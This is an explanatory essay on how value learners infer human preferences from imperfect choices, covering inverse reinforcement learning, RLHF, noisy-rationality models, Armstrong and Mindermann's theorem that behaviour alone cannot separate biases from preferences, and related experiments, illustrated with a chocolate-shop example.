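# How a value learner can tell human mistakes from human preferences

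## Learning what people want from imperfect choices

A value learner is a computer system that tries to work out what people want from what they do, say or rate. Engineers build such systems because writing down in advance what people want fails for all but simple tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to score the scrambling from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough scoring rule often produces a robot that scores well without doing what the person wants. A value learner instead starts from choice data, a record of actions, purchases, comparisons or ratings. From this data it infers a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it.

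People get distracted, misread labels and fall for sales tricks, so their choices don't always reflect what they want. A learner that treats every choice as a preference will repeat their mistakes, but if it dismisses choices as mistakes too readily, it will overrule things they actually want.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to supply a reward function for an artificial agent that must do well in some domain. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour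 much more compactly than a list of actions does. For example, a driver's thousands of small steering movements might be summarised as staying in lane, keeping a distance and arriving soon, and those aims still apply on a road the driver has never seen. However, several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, as the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

IRL needs somebody who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviours that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. As the answers came in, one program fitted a reward function to them while another learned to score well on it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to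 do a backflip.

This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way of training language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that RLHF is now only one of several training stages. Lambert also remarks that RLHF and IRL share the same basic problem, although researchers tend to treat them as separate fields.

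Comparisons and demonstrations can be modelled in the same way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A rater comparing two clips chooses between those clips, while a person demonstrating a task chooses from everything they could have done. Nobody writes down that larger set, so the designer has to guess it, and a bad guess can lead the learner to the wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

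### The planner and the choice formula

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term *planner* for whatever connects what a person wants with what the person does. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for how the person acts in each situation. It contains all of the person's good sense and all of their failings. For example, an overconfident planner picks actions that are unlikely to work because it overestimates their chances of success (the AI researcher Rohin Shah gave this example in an interview with Daniel Filan). A learner observes only the person's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine how much of it to attribute to the planner and how much to the reward function.

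Most designers get round this by assuming a planner. The standard one, for a choice between two options, is:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

P is the probability that the person picks option A over option B. The rewards r(A) and r(B) are numbers that measure how much the person wants each option. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. Researchers call such a chooser Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. With β fixed at 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the model usually used in RLHF.

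Suppose A is worth one unit more than B. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. They pick A about 55% of the time at β = 0.2, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. When β is very large, they almost never pick B.

Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the choice probabilities, because only the gap between the rewards matters. Halving β and doubling every reward doesn't change them either, so nobody can estimate β from choices alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires a known reward function to calibrate against. The value of β still matters. In the experiments of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting β too high, which means trusting people's choices too much, was especially harmful to the inferred rewards.

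Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe a more basic limitation of the formula in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*: a fixed β treats every departure from what the person really wants as random noise, equally likely everywhere. Christiano and colleagues adjusted for carelessness by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but this doesn't account for mistakes that lean in one direction, as they often do. Shah told Filan that if somebody makes the same mistake every time in the same situation, a noisily rational model could treat it as a mistake only by assuming an unlikely run of chance, like a coin that keeps coming up tails. The learner will instead conclude that the person wanted that outcome. If a person picks A over B nine times in ten, the learner will estimate β(r(A) − r(B)) at about 2.2, whether the person prefers A or was misled by a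 label.

### One purchase, six readings

A shop sells two bars of chocolate, one for £1 and one for £3. A shopper buys the £3 bar. A value learner, acting as a shopping assistant, has the receipt and will place the next order.

Perhaps the shopper meant to take the £1 bar but glanced at a phone and picked up the neighbouring bar instead. That is a slip, a single action the person did not intend and would undo if they noticed it. The assistant should order the £1 bar.

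Or the £3 bar was at eye level and the shopper took it without looking further. People have limited time and attention, and choosing within those limits is called bounded rationality. The receipt is almost no evidence of which bar the shopper likes better, because the shopper never compared them. A learner that assumes the shopper chose between two bars has misjudged the set of options, the kind of error Jeon and colleagues warn of. The sensible next step is to show the shopper both bars side by side and let them pick.

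Now suppose the shopper avoids palm oil and chose the £3 bar because they wrongly believed it contained none. Ordering the same bar again would be a mistake, and so might switching to the £1 bar, which may contain palm oil too. The assistant should correct the shopper's belief and look for a bar without palm oil, even one the shopper has never bought.

Chocolate priced at £3 looks cheap beside a sign for a £40 gift box. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. The St. Louis Fed's *The Anchoring Effect* (2021) explains that the first price a customer sees in a shop becomes the reference point for later ones. An assistant reading the receipt should account for this by finding out what the shopper would pay without the sign, rather than taking £3 as what the chocolate is worth to them.

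In the fifth reading, which is harder, the shopper reliably prefers the more expensive brand, but only because old advertisements tied it to wealth, and would be embarrassed to find this out. In the choice data, this preference looks just like a taste. The shopper's reaction to learning where it came from would distinguish the two, so the assistant should point out the pattern and ask before ordering again.

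Alternatively, this shopper may prefer the taste of the £3 bar. In that case the assistant should order it again, and probably keep ordering it if the price rises a little.

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has used chocolate in several examples to show that the same choices can come from a bias or a preference. In *Anchoring vs taste*, a person watches a film scene and then says how much they would pay for a chocolate bar. In one version, a character spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar and shows whether it has nuts. In both versions, the person answers £1 or £3 depending on what the scene shows, yet most people would call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a taste.

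His *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes an auction in which the announcer mentions a number and then says "sweet" for milk chocolate or "sour" for dark. One bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, but anchoring bias raises the bid by €10 after the number 60 and lowers it by €10 after 0. On hearing 60 and then "sweet", this bidder offers €50. A second bidder has no anchoring bias but enjoys naming prices close to numbers heard recently, and the enjoyment is worth €10. A third is anchored and prefers dark chocolate, but the pleasant sound of "sweet" adds €10 to the bid and the unpleasant sound of "sour" takes €10 off. All three make identical bids in every round. Armstrong counts six such combinations of bias and preference.

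People also disagree about which choices reflect bias and which reflect preference. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong adds the case of a rude seller. He ran no experiment, but he expects people to pay less for the same chocolate when the seller is rude, and to disagree about whether that is irrational. The rudeness has no effect on the chocolate, but a customer may well care about how a seller behaves.

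### Armstrong's six categories

Armstrong made an early attempt to sort such cases in a 2016 post, *Goal completion*, which asks how an AI might separate true preferences from things that only look like preferences from outside. He proposed six terms:

| Armstrong's term | His definition | In the chocolate shop |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The action a person selects does not lead to the correct action | The shopper reaches for the £1 bar and the hand closes on the other |
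| Error | The person selects the wrong action | The shopper momentarily mixes up the two bars |
| Bias | The person follows the wrong plan | The shopper always takes the first bar in sight |
| Prejudice | The person has a preference they would not agree with if it came to their conscious notice | The shopper favours the brand because of old advertisements |
| Known prejudice | The person knows about the prejudice but can't correct it | The shopper knows what the advertisements did and buys the brand anyway |
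| Preference | "A preference is a preference" | The £3 bar tastes better |

Other work uses some of these words differently. In most work on value learning, noise means any random variation in choices that has no consistent direction, which covers both of Armstrong's first two rows. A slip could fall in either row, depending on whether the person made the wrong decision or carried out the decision wrongly. Armstrong's noise can have a consistent direction, as with his imaginary rocket, whose engine sometimes gives less thrust than the pilot asked for but never more.

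He uses "bias" broadly. A wrong plan can come from bounded rationality or from a false belief, and his example is an overconfident pilot who believes that the engine never falls short. In the narrower and more common sense, a bias is a systematic shift in one direction, caused by something the person may regard as irrelevant. Anchoring is the textbook case, but it doesn't fit neatly into the table. The anchored shopper has no obviously wrong plan and would probably disown the influence of the gift-box sign if told about it, which makes anchoring look more like a prejudice.

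Armstrong uses "prejudice" to mean a preference that the person doesn't endorse. He gives racism and sexism as obvious examples, but the term also covers trivial habits that have nothing to do with other people. A known prejudice also involves a failure of self-control, which can make the person's choices hard to interpret. A shopper who distrusts their attraction to the brand may avoid the confectionery aisle, yet buy the £3 bar whenever an errand takes them there. A learner could record a preference for avoiding the aisle and another for buying the bar, but the shopper would accept neither as a description of what they want.

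The table has no row for an endorsed bias, a systematic shift that the person accepts once somebody explains it. In Armstrong's scheme, if the AI asks about a prejudice and the person agrees with it, the prejudice becomes a true preference that the person had not known about. This works only if the person would give the same answer however the AI phrased the question. Some judgements depend on which explanation comes first, and the scheme does not account for them.

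Armstrong called this a "preliminary look" and warned that the categories were not sharp, especially when the learner has seen only a few choices. He deliberately used non-standard terms. He was looking for differences an AI could detect, and planned to check afterwards whether they matched the concepts people care about. By 2021, in *What are biases anyway*, he had built many more toy agents and found none of them very universal, because "bias" covers several different kinds of thing. Bounded rationality changes how a person predicts consequences, while Boltzmann noise changes how the person picks an action. Anchoring could be a flaw in a rule of thumb for estimating quantities, or it could count as a preference. A prejudice has the same form as a preference, so a designer who looks for mistakes only in how people predict consequences and pick actions will classify the shopper's brand loyalty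 as a preference.

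## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

Armstrong's categories help a learner only if it can tell which category a choice belongs to. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether observing the person could ever be enough to do this. They assumed a learner that can already predict perfectly what the person would do in every possible situation. Further observation wouldn't help this learner, and it still can't work out what the person wants.

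### The theorem and its proof

A person moves through a set of situations, choosing from a fixed list of actions. The learner knows how each action leads from one situation to the next. The person's policy π gives one action for every situation. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. A planner p turns R into p(R), the policy that a person with that planner, whose wants R describes, would follow. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed policy if p(R) = π.

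Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, for any planner that can produce π, there is by definition some reward function that makes it do so. Observing π therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that cannot produce π for any reward function.

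Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the person's preferences. Other ambiguities disappear once the learner has seen a rational person act in enough different environments. More environments don't necessarily help when the person may be irrational, because a planner can be irrational in all of them.

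Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. The result also has a probabilistic version. To calculate how likely the observed behaviour is under a given reward function, a learner must add up the behaviour's probability under each planner the person might have, weighted by how probable that planner is. The learner must get those weights from something other than the behaviour.

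A learner that can't identify the reward function can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Regret is the reward it could have obtained for the person minus the reward it did obtain. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever such a learner does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose a shopping assistant places a single order for one of two chocolate bars, and rewards run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the assistant always orders the £1 bar, its regret is 2 when the person values that bar at −1 and the other at 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst case to an average regret of 1, and no other rule does better. The bound covers only the worst case, and how likely that case is again depends on assumptions about planners.

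### Five explanations of one shopper

The chocolate shop can be simplified to two situations and two actions. Either the sign for the £40 gift box is up or it isn't, and the shopper buys either the £1 bar or the £3 bar. The shopper always buys the £3 bar when the sign is up and the £1 bar when it isn't.

A sensible explanation is anchoring. Suppose the £1 bar is worth 0.5 to the shopper and the £3 bar is worth 0.2, with or without the sign. The planner picks whichever bar looks best, but the sign makes the £3 bar look 0.5 better than it is. With the sign up, the planner picks the £3 bar, which scores 0.7 against the £1 bar's 0.5. Without the sign, the £3 bar scores only 0.2, so the planner picks the £1 bar.

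Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any behaviour. The first combines an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward function and outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The third combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

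They also show that if a pair (p, R) of planner and reward function fits the behaviour, so does its opposite, (−p, −R). The planner −p reverses the sign of every reward it receives and then does what p would do, so given −R it behaves exactly as p does given R.

| Explanation | Rewards with the sign up (£1 bar, £3 bar) | Rewards with no sign (£1 bar, £3 bar) | How the planner chooses | What the assistant should order |
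|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored shopper | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2 | Highest reward, after adding 0.5 to the £3 bar if the sign is up | Always the £1 bar |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows the policy regardless | Anything |
| Greedy planner | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Highest reward | Whatever the shopper would buy |
| Anti-greedy planner | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Lowest reward | Whatever the shopper would not buy |
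| Anchored shopper with signs reversed | −0.5, −0.2 | −0.5, −0.2 | Reverses every sign, then chooses like the anchored shopper | Always the £3 bar |

All five pairs predict every purchase correctly. An assistant that orders one of two bars in each of two situations can follow only four possible rules, and each rule is right under at least one row of the table.

Armstrong's earlier essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* makes the point with a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another button instead. The machine may have wanted the first button, in which case the switch worked like coercive brain surgery. It may have wanted the second button all along, and the switch freed it from a social obligation. Or the switch may have changed which button it enjoys. A reader objected that a retractable pen also behaves differently when somebody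 presses a button, and that we should conclude pens have no preferences. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially ones people haven't examined, are just as easily swayed by things that may or may not matter. Advertising is an everyday example. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a learner that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from the sales that they really like the product. The same sales figures also fit the explanation that the advertisements overrode the customers' wishes.

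### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That preference may not help a value learner discard explanations that seem contrived, such as that a shopper consistently does what they hate most. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something, and the contrived explanations are very simple by that measure.

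A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines can also turn the shortest program for the policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs. Reversing the signs of a pair also takes little code, so a pair and its opposite have similar complexity.

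Armstrong and Mindermann proved both claims only for programming languages they call reasonable. A program's length depends on the language, and somebody could design one in which the sensible pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long. In a reasonable language, small operations such as reversing a sign add no more than some constant to a program's length. How small the constant must be is a matter of intuition, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The constant matters in practice because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit. A ten-bit difference between a pair and its opposite would mean odds of about a thousand to one in favour of whichever is shorter in the chosen language.

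Two obvious repairs fail. The first is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, since the greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this doesn't help if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards, because it can then recognise the policy inside that program and run it just once. The second is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but still allows mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent when the sign is up and greedy when it's down.

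Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining claim, which they label a conjecture and argue for informally, is that the sensible pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to record how strong each bias is in each situation, including why anchoring seems to move the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. It also depends on judgements that vary between people. They cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

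Armstrong later put the argument in terms of information. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour, because the behaviour can be calculated from them but not the other way round. The extra information has to come from outside the behaviour.

That is true, but it doesn't establish the conjecture, because an object can contain more information than another and still have an equally short program. For example, physical laws and the starting state of the universe determine what would have happened otherwise as well as what did happen, yet they may still be the shortest way to generate the record of what happened. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by running a sensible planner on a sensible reward function. The degenerate pairs, which all contain a program for the behaviour, would then be slightly longer than the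 sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the sensible pair is probably complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and they don't show that a program shorter than the sensible pair can generate it. The result about reversed signs doesn't rely on the conjecture, since the sensible pair's exact opposite would be nearly as simple even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all.

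### The wheel, the nuts and the limits of experiments

In both of Armstrong's film scenes, the viewer's price is £1 + £2x. In one scene, x is 1 if the wheel lands on £100, and in the other, x is 1 if the bar has nuts; otherwise x is 0. We cannot tell from the formula or the prices that the wheel's effect is a bias and the nuts' effect is a preference.

Armstrong suggests that a learner could tell mistakes from preferences by looking inside the person. He imagines a mind with a modeller that lists what matters about a purchase and an assessor that returns a price. In a human-like mind, the modeller passes on the question about chocolate and the fact about nuts but leaves out the wheel. The wheel still affects the price because the film also reaches the assessor. A designer can then add a rule that anything the modeller leaves out is irrelevant to what the person wants, which makes the wheel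 a bias and the nuts probably a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a rule a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone can't supply. If another mind's modeller passes on the wheel and omits the nuts, the same rule makes the nuts a bias and the wheel probably a preference, even though both minds give identical prices.

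An appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann applies the idea to poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, having judged from his manner that he has the better hand. We could tell which by inspecting her program. It would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when the chance is high, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it is low. This inspection works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. Brains have no such labels, so the learner needs a further assumption about what the parts of a brain represent.

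In Armstrong's chocolate auction, six combinations of bias and preference lead to identical bids, so a learner needs about 2.6 bits of further information to pick one. Experiments seem like an easier way to get that information. Suppose the experimenter lets the bidders choose the number that the announcer reads out. A bidder who enjoys naming prices close to recent numbers should choose 0, so that they can bid low and still get the enjoyment. An anchored bidder who knows about the bias should choose the price they already meant to bid, and one who doesn't know might choose at random.

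If the bidder chooses their intended price, anchoring seems the better explanation. But someone who defends the view that the bidder is rational can say that the bidder also enjoys choosing numbers close to their own valuation. Most people would find that absurd, but Armstrong replies that they do so only because they already assume that people want money and either know how to cancel out an anchor or think the number irrelevant. These assumptions are true of humans, but they didn't come from the experiment. The theorem covers experiments in any case, because the policy already includes how the person would respond to each one.

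A recent result shows how much an experiment can help under such assumptions. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options, such as restaurants, whose chances of success are unknown, and learns from the results. Suppose a biased user remembers 40% of bad meals as good. A restaurant that is good half the time will then seem good 70% of the time. The user will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the restaurants really were as good as they seem to the biased user. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method can distinguish the two users from their choices alone. Their classifiers, given up to 800 choices per simulated user, were right 50% of the time.

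Biechy and colleagues then studied confirmation bias, in which the more confident a user already is, the more bad results they dismiss. The learner can test for this by forcing an option to fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user keeps going back. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row reliably separated the two kinds of user. The method depends on knowing in advance that the user has either this bias or none. A user who returns out of habit would look biased, and forced failures give no information about some fixed biases. The researchers ran no trials with people, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would severely frustrate real users, make them lose trust in the system or drive them away.

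### What people already agree on

People nevertheless judge each other's rationality all the time, and they often agree. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong notes that nobody defends anchoring by saying that people truly value prices close to numbers they have just heard. He takes this agreement as a sign that people carry similar internal models of one another. Armstrong and Mindermann draw the same conclusion from their theorem. Because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour.

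This is a good reason to think that the problem has workable solutions. A learner doesn't need a proof that anchoring is a bias if everyone it serves thinks so. But people agree less about cases like the rude seller, where the learner most needs help. The learner also can't avoid the theorem by asking people which of their choices were mistakes. Their answers are behaviour too, so the learner could choose a planner that explains them away, as it could for any other action. To use the answers, it has to assume that they are at least roughly true. Most designers would accept that assumption, though Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own rationality change with how the issue is presented.

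### Learning the planner from data

If a few assumptions are enough, a value learner might learn the rest from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Designers who correct for one particular bias go wrong if the person has a different one, so they trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, whatever its biases, while inferring the rewards.

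"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" first assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a person who maximises a reward in every task behaves the same as one who minimises its negative. The paper therefore adds one of two further assumptions. The first is that the person is close to optimal, so the neural network that models their planning is trained to imitate a perfect planner before it sees any of their behaviour. The second is that the learner knows the true rewards for some of the tasks. It learns how the person plans from those tasks, then uses that to infer the rewards in the rest.

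Shah and colleagues simulated people with programs that moved around 14-by-14 grids, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some programs were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some underestimated or overestimated their chance of slipping. Others were optimal, and every type also had a noisy version. To score a learner, Shah and colleagues found the best plan for the rewards it had inferred and measured how much true reward that plan earned.

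| What the learner assumed | Average reward earned, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Same planner in every task, nothing more | −3.9% to 2.6%, depending on the training method |
| The walker is optimal | 67.0% |
| The walker is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Same planner in every task, and close to optimal | 85.0% to 86.4%, depending on the training method |
| Same planner in every task, with true rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |

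The top row illustrates the theorem. Without a further assumption, the inferred rewards were about as useful as random ones. Yet one of these learners was the best of all at predicting behaviour. On new grids it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal walker's moves, compared with 60% to 64% for the other neural networks. A designer who chose a learner by its predictions would have picked one whose inferred rewards were useless.

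When the walker was optimal, learned planners earned about 87% of the maximum, against 98.1% for an exact planning algorithm used in place of the neural network. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact algorithm assumed an optimal walker, and it earned about 9% for two of the noisy types, so its average over all the walkers was 71.9%. Either way, better neural planners would reduce the loss from learning the planner. The larger doubt is whether real people plan in the same way from task to task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem.

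An experimenter can plausibly know the true rewards for some tasks. In his interview with Shah, Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If somebody wants to win at all, two tickets with separate chances of being drawn are worth twice as much as one, so the experimenter knows the reward function for that task. Shah liked the idea but had lost confidence in the wider plan. He was fairly sure that inferring a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he expected such inference to be a small part of what a helpful assistant does.

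*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes instead that the person learns to act optimally over time. This assumption suits a beginner whose mistakes fade with practice. But a bias that never fades, and anchoring may be one, would still look like a preference.

### Asking a language model

Language models are an easier source of shared assumptions, because their training data includes psychology textbooks and many remarks about other people's foolish choices. Armstrong has suggested that an AI that has already learned human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. The theorem would still apply to such an AI, because its designer would be adding the normative assumption that this research is a good guide to what counts as a mistake.

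Horter and colleagues tested something close to this in 2026 by asking language models which of two answers to the same question was more biased. GPT-5.2 Thinking picked correctly 98% of the time on questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. A much smaller model, Mistral-7B, reached 82% on a larger set covering 29 biases, but only after the researchers corrected for the biases on which it consistently picked the wrong answer. They used 20 labelled examples per bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts. This is a practical version of the reversed-sign problem, in which a reliably wrong judge is as informative as a reliably right one, but only to someone who knows which it is.

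The researchers then used these verdicts in training. They lowered the rationality parameter β for any comparison in which the preferred answer looked biased, so that those comparisons counted for less. In the larger test, the biased answer was preferred in three-quarters of the training comparisons. A model trained with a fixed β of 1 chose the unbiased answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a model trained with the adjusted β. For biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, this rate rose by over 80 percentage points, but it barely changed for biases where the judge's accuracy was close to chance.

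These results suggest that language models can reproduce the textbook verdicts. They are weaker evidence about cases where people disagree. The biased preferences were simulated, and the datasets' creators had already decided which answers were unbiased, so the answer key supplied the normative assumption. Neither dataset tests whether a model can tell an anchored shopper from one who simply likes the £3 bar.

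Another experiment suggests that models may infer preferences from choices too readily. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) showed language models the choices people had made between amounts in two invented currencies. Somebody who takes 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas may simply be taking the larger amount, but GPT-4o inferred a preference for Tenits in every query. The models tested then favoured that currency in their own choices, almost as strongly as when people really had preferred one currency. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

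## Random noise and slips

Random variation is the easiest human imperfection for a value learner to handle, because collecting more choices averages it out. Suppose a person values option A at one unit more than option B and follows the choice formula with β = 1. They pick A 73% of the time, so a learner that sees only one choice has about a one in four chance of getting the order wrong. After 21 choices, the chance that B is ahead is about 1%. At β = 3, the person picks A 95% of the time, and the chance that B is ahead is even lower after only three choices.

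Now suppose A is really worth one unit less than B, but an irrelevant cue, such as a sign beside A, makes it look two units better than it is. The apparent difference is −1 + 2 = 1, so the person again picks A 73% of the time.

| Choices observed (β = 1) | Chance that most of them favour the better option: noise only | Chance that most of them favour the better option: noise plus the cue |
|---|---|---|
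| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 11 | 95% | 5% |
| 21 | 99% | 1% |

More data makes the learner equally confident in both cases, but in the second it is confident of the wrong answer.

### How exact β has to be

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if a person follows the choice formula, a learner with plenty of data will rank every possible policy in the right order even if it assumes the wrong β.

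A wrong β does more damage when the learner observes only a few choices. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option worth two units less than the alternative. If the learner assumes β = 1, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 12%, so the learner still considers that function plausible. At β = 3 the probability is 0.25%, and the learner nearly rules out that function because of one mistake. This helps explain why overestimating β was so harmful in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, where the learner typically saw five pieces of feedback. The paper advises designers who are unsure of β to guess low.

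It also tested whether a well-chosen β could make up for consistent errors. In simulations, fitting β to people's behaviour helped when they were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows theoretically that a learner that is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts later rewards loses any guarantee that its inferred reward function is close to the true one.

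### Where people are noisy

The choice formula implies that mistakes become very rare when one option is much better. At β = 1, a person choosing between options ten units apart would choose the worse one about once in 22,000 times. Christiano and colleagues thought that raters make slips at a constant rate however obvious the answer is, so they assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so their model never puts the chance of a wrong answer below 5%. Without this adjustment, a single stray click could make the learner greatly underestimate how much better one option is.

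People seem to contradict themselves more often on close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed ten people the same pairs of chatbot answers three days apart and hid their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 cases (59%) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance, but it is in the direction the formula predicts. If the 46 pairs were all equally close and each choice was made independently, 74% agreement would mean that people pick their usual favourite about 85% of the time.

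Repeating a question measures only the random noise in a person's answers. A cue that misleads them once will probably mislead them again, so their mistaken answers will look reliable.

The amount of noise also depends on how similar the options are. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They gave each model one score and predicted the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, enough to turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. Near-copies share most of their quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Bakshi and colleagues suggest, but have not shown, that the reward models used in RLHF may have the same problem with a single β.

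### Why bias is worse than noise

Averaging inconsistent ratings isn't always safe, even when they look like noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That variation may well be random. But they also studied a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

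The inconsistent raters may really be more permissive, but random answering could also explain part of the gap, because random scores on this scale average 50 and so pull down the rating of anything clearly harmful. Either way, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people wouldn't remove the gap.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains when averaging ratings works. If stress affects each rater's judgements independently and doesn't shift them in any direction on average, averaging more ratings will reduce the error. If distressing work pushes most raters in the same direction for months, the shift will remain however many ratings are averaged, even if the raters never influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to look for such a shift but haven't measured one.

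Armstrong argues that bias is much worse than noise for a value learner, and illustrates this with an anchoring experiment. Students first say whether they would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then say what they would pay. Suppose they value a keyboard at $25, their offers vary randomly with a standard deviation of $5, and the anchor pulls each offer a quarter of the way towards the student's number. A student whose number is 85 will offer about $40. Noise alone would produce an offer that high about once in 740 times, so a few such students are enough to rule out the theory that everyone values the keyboard at $25 and their offers vary only through noise.

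The two remaining theories are that the students value the keyboard at $25 and have an anchoring bias, or that the keyboard really is worth more to students with higher numbers. Both fit the offers equally well and are about equally complicated, as with Armstrong's film scenes of the wheel and the nuts. A designer could make the learner treat complicated preferences as less likely than complicated biases. But people have complicated tastes in food and music, and the learner would then be liable to mistake those for biases too.

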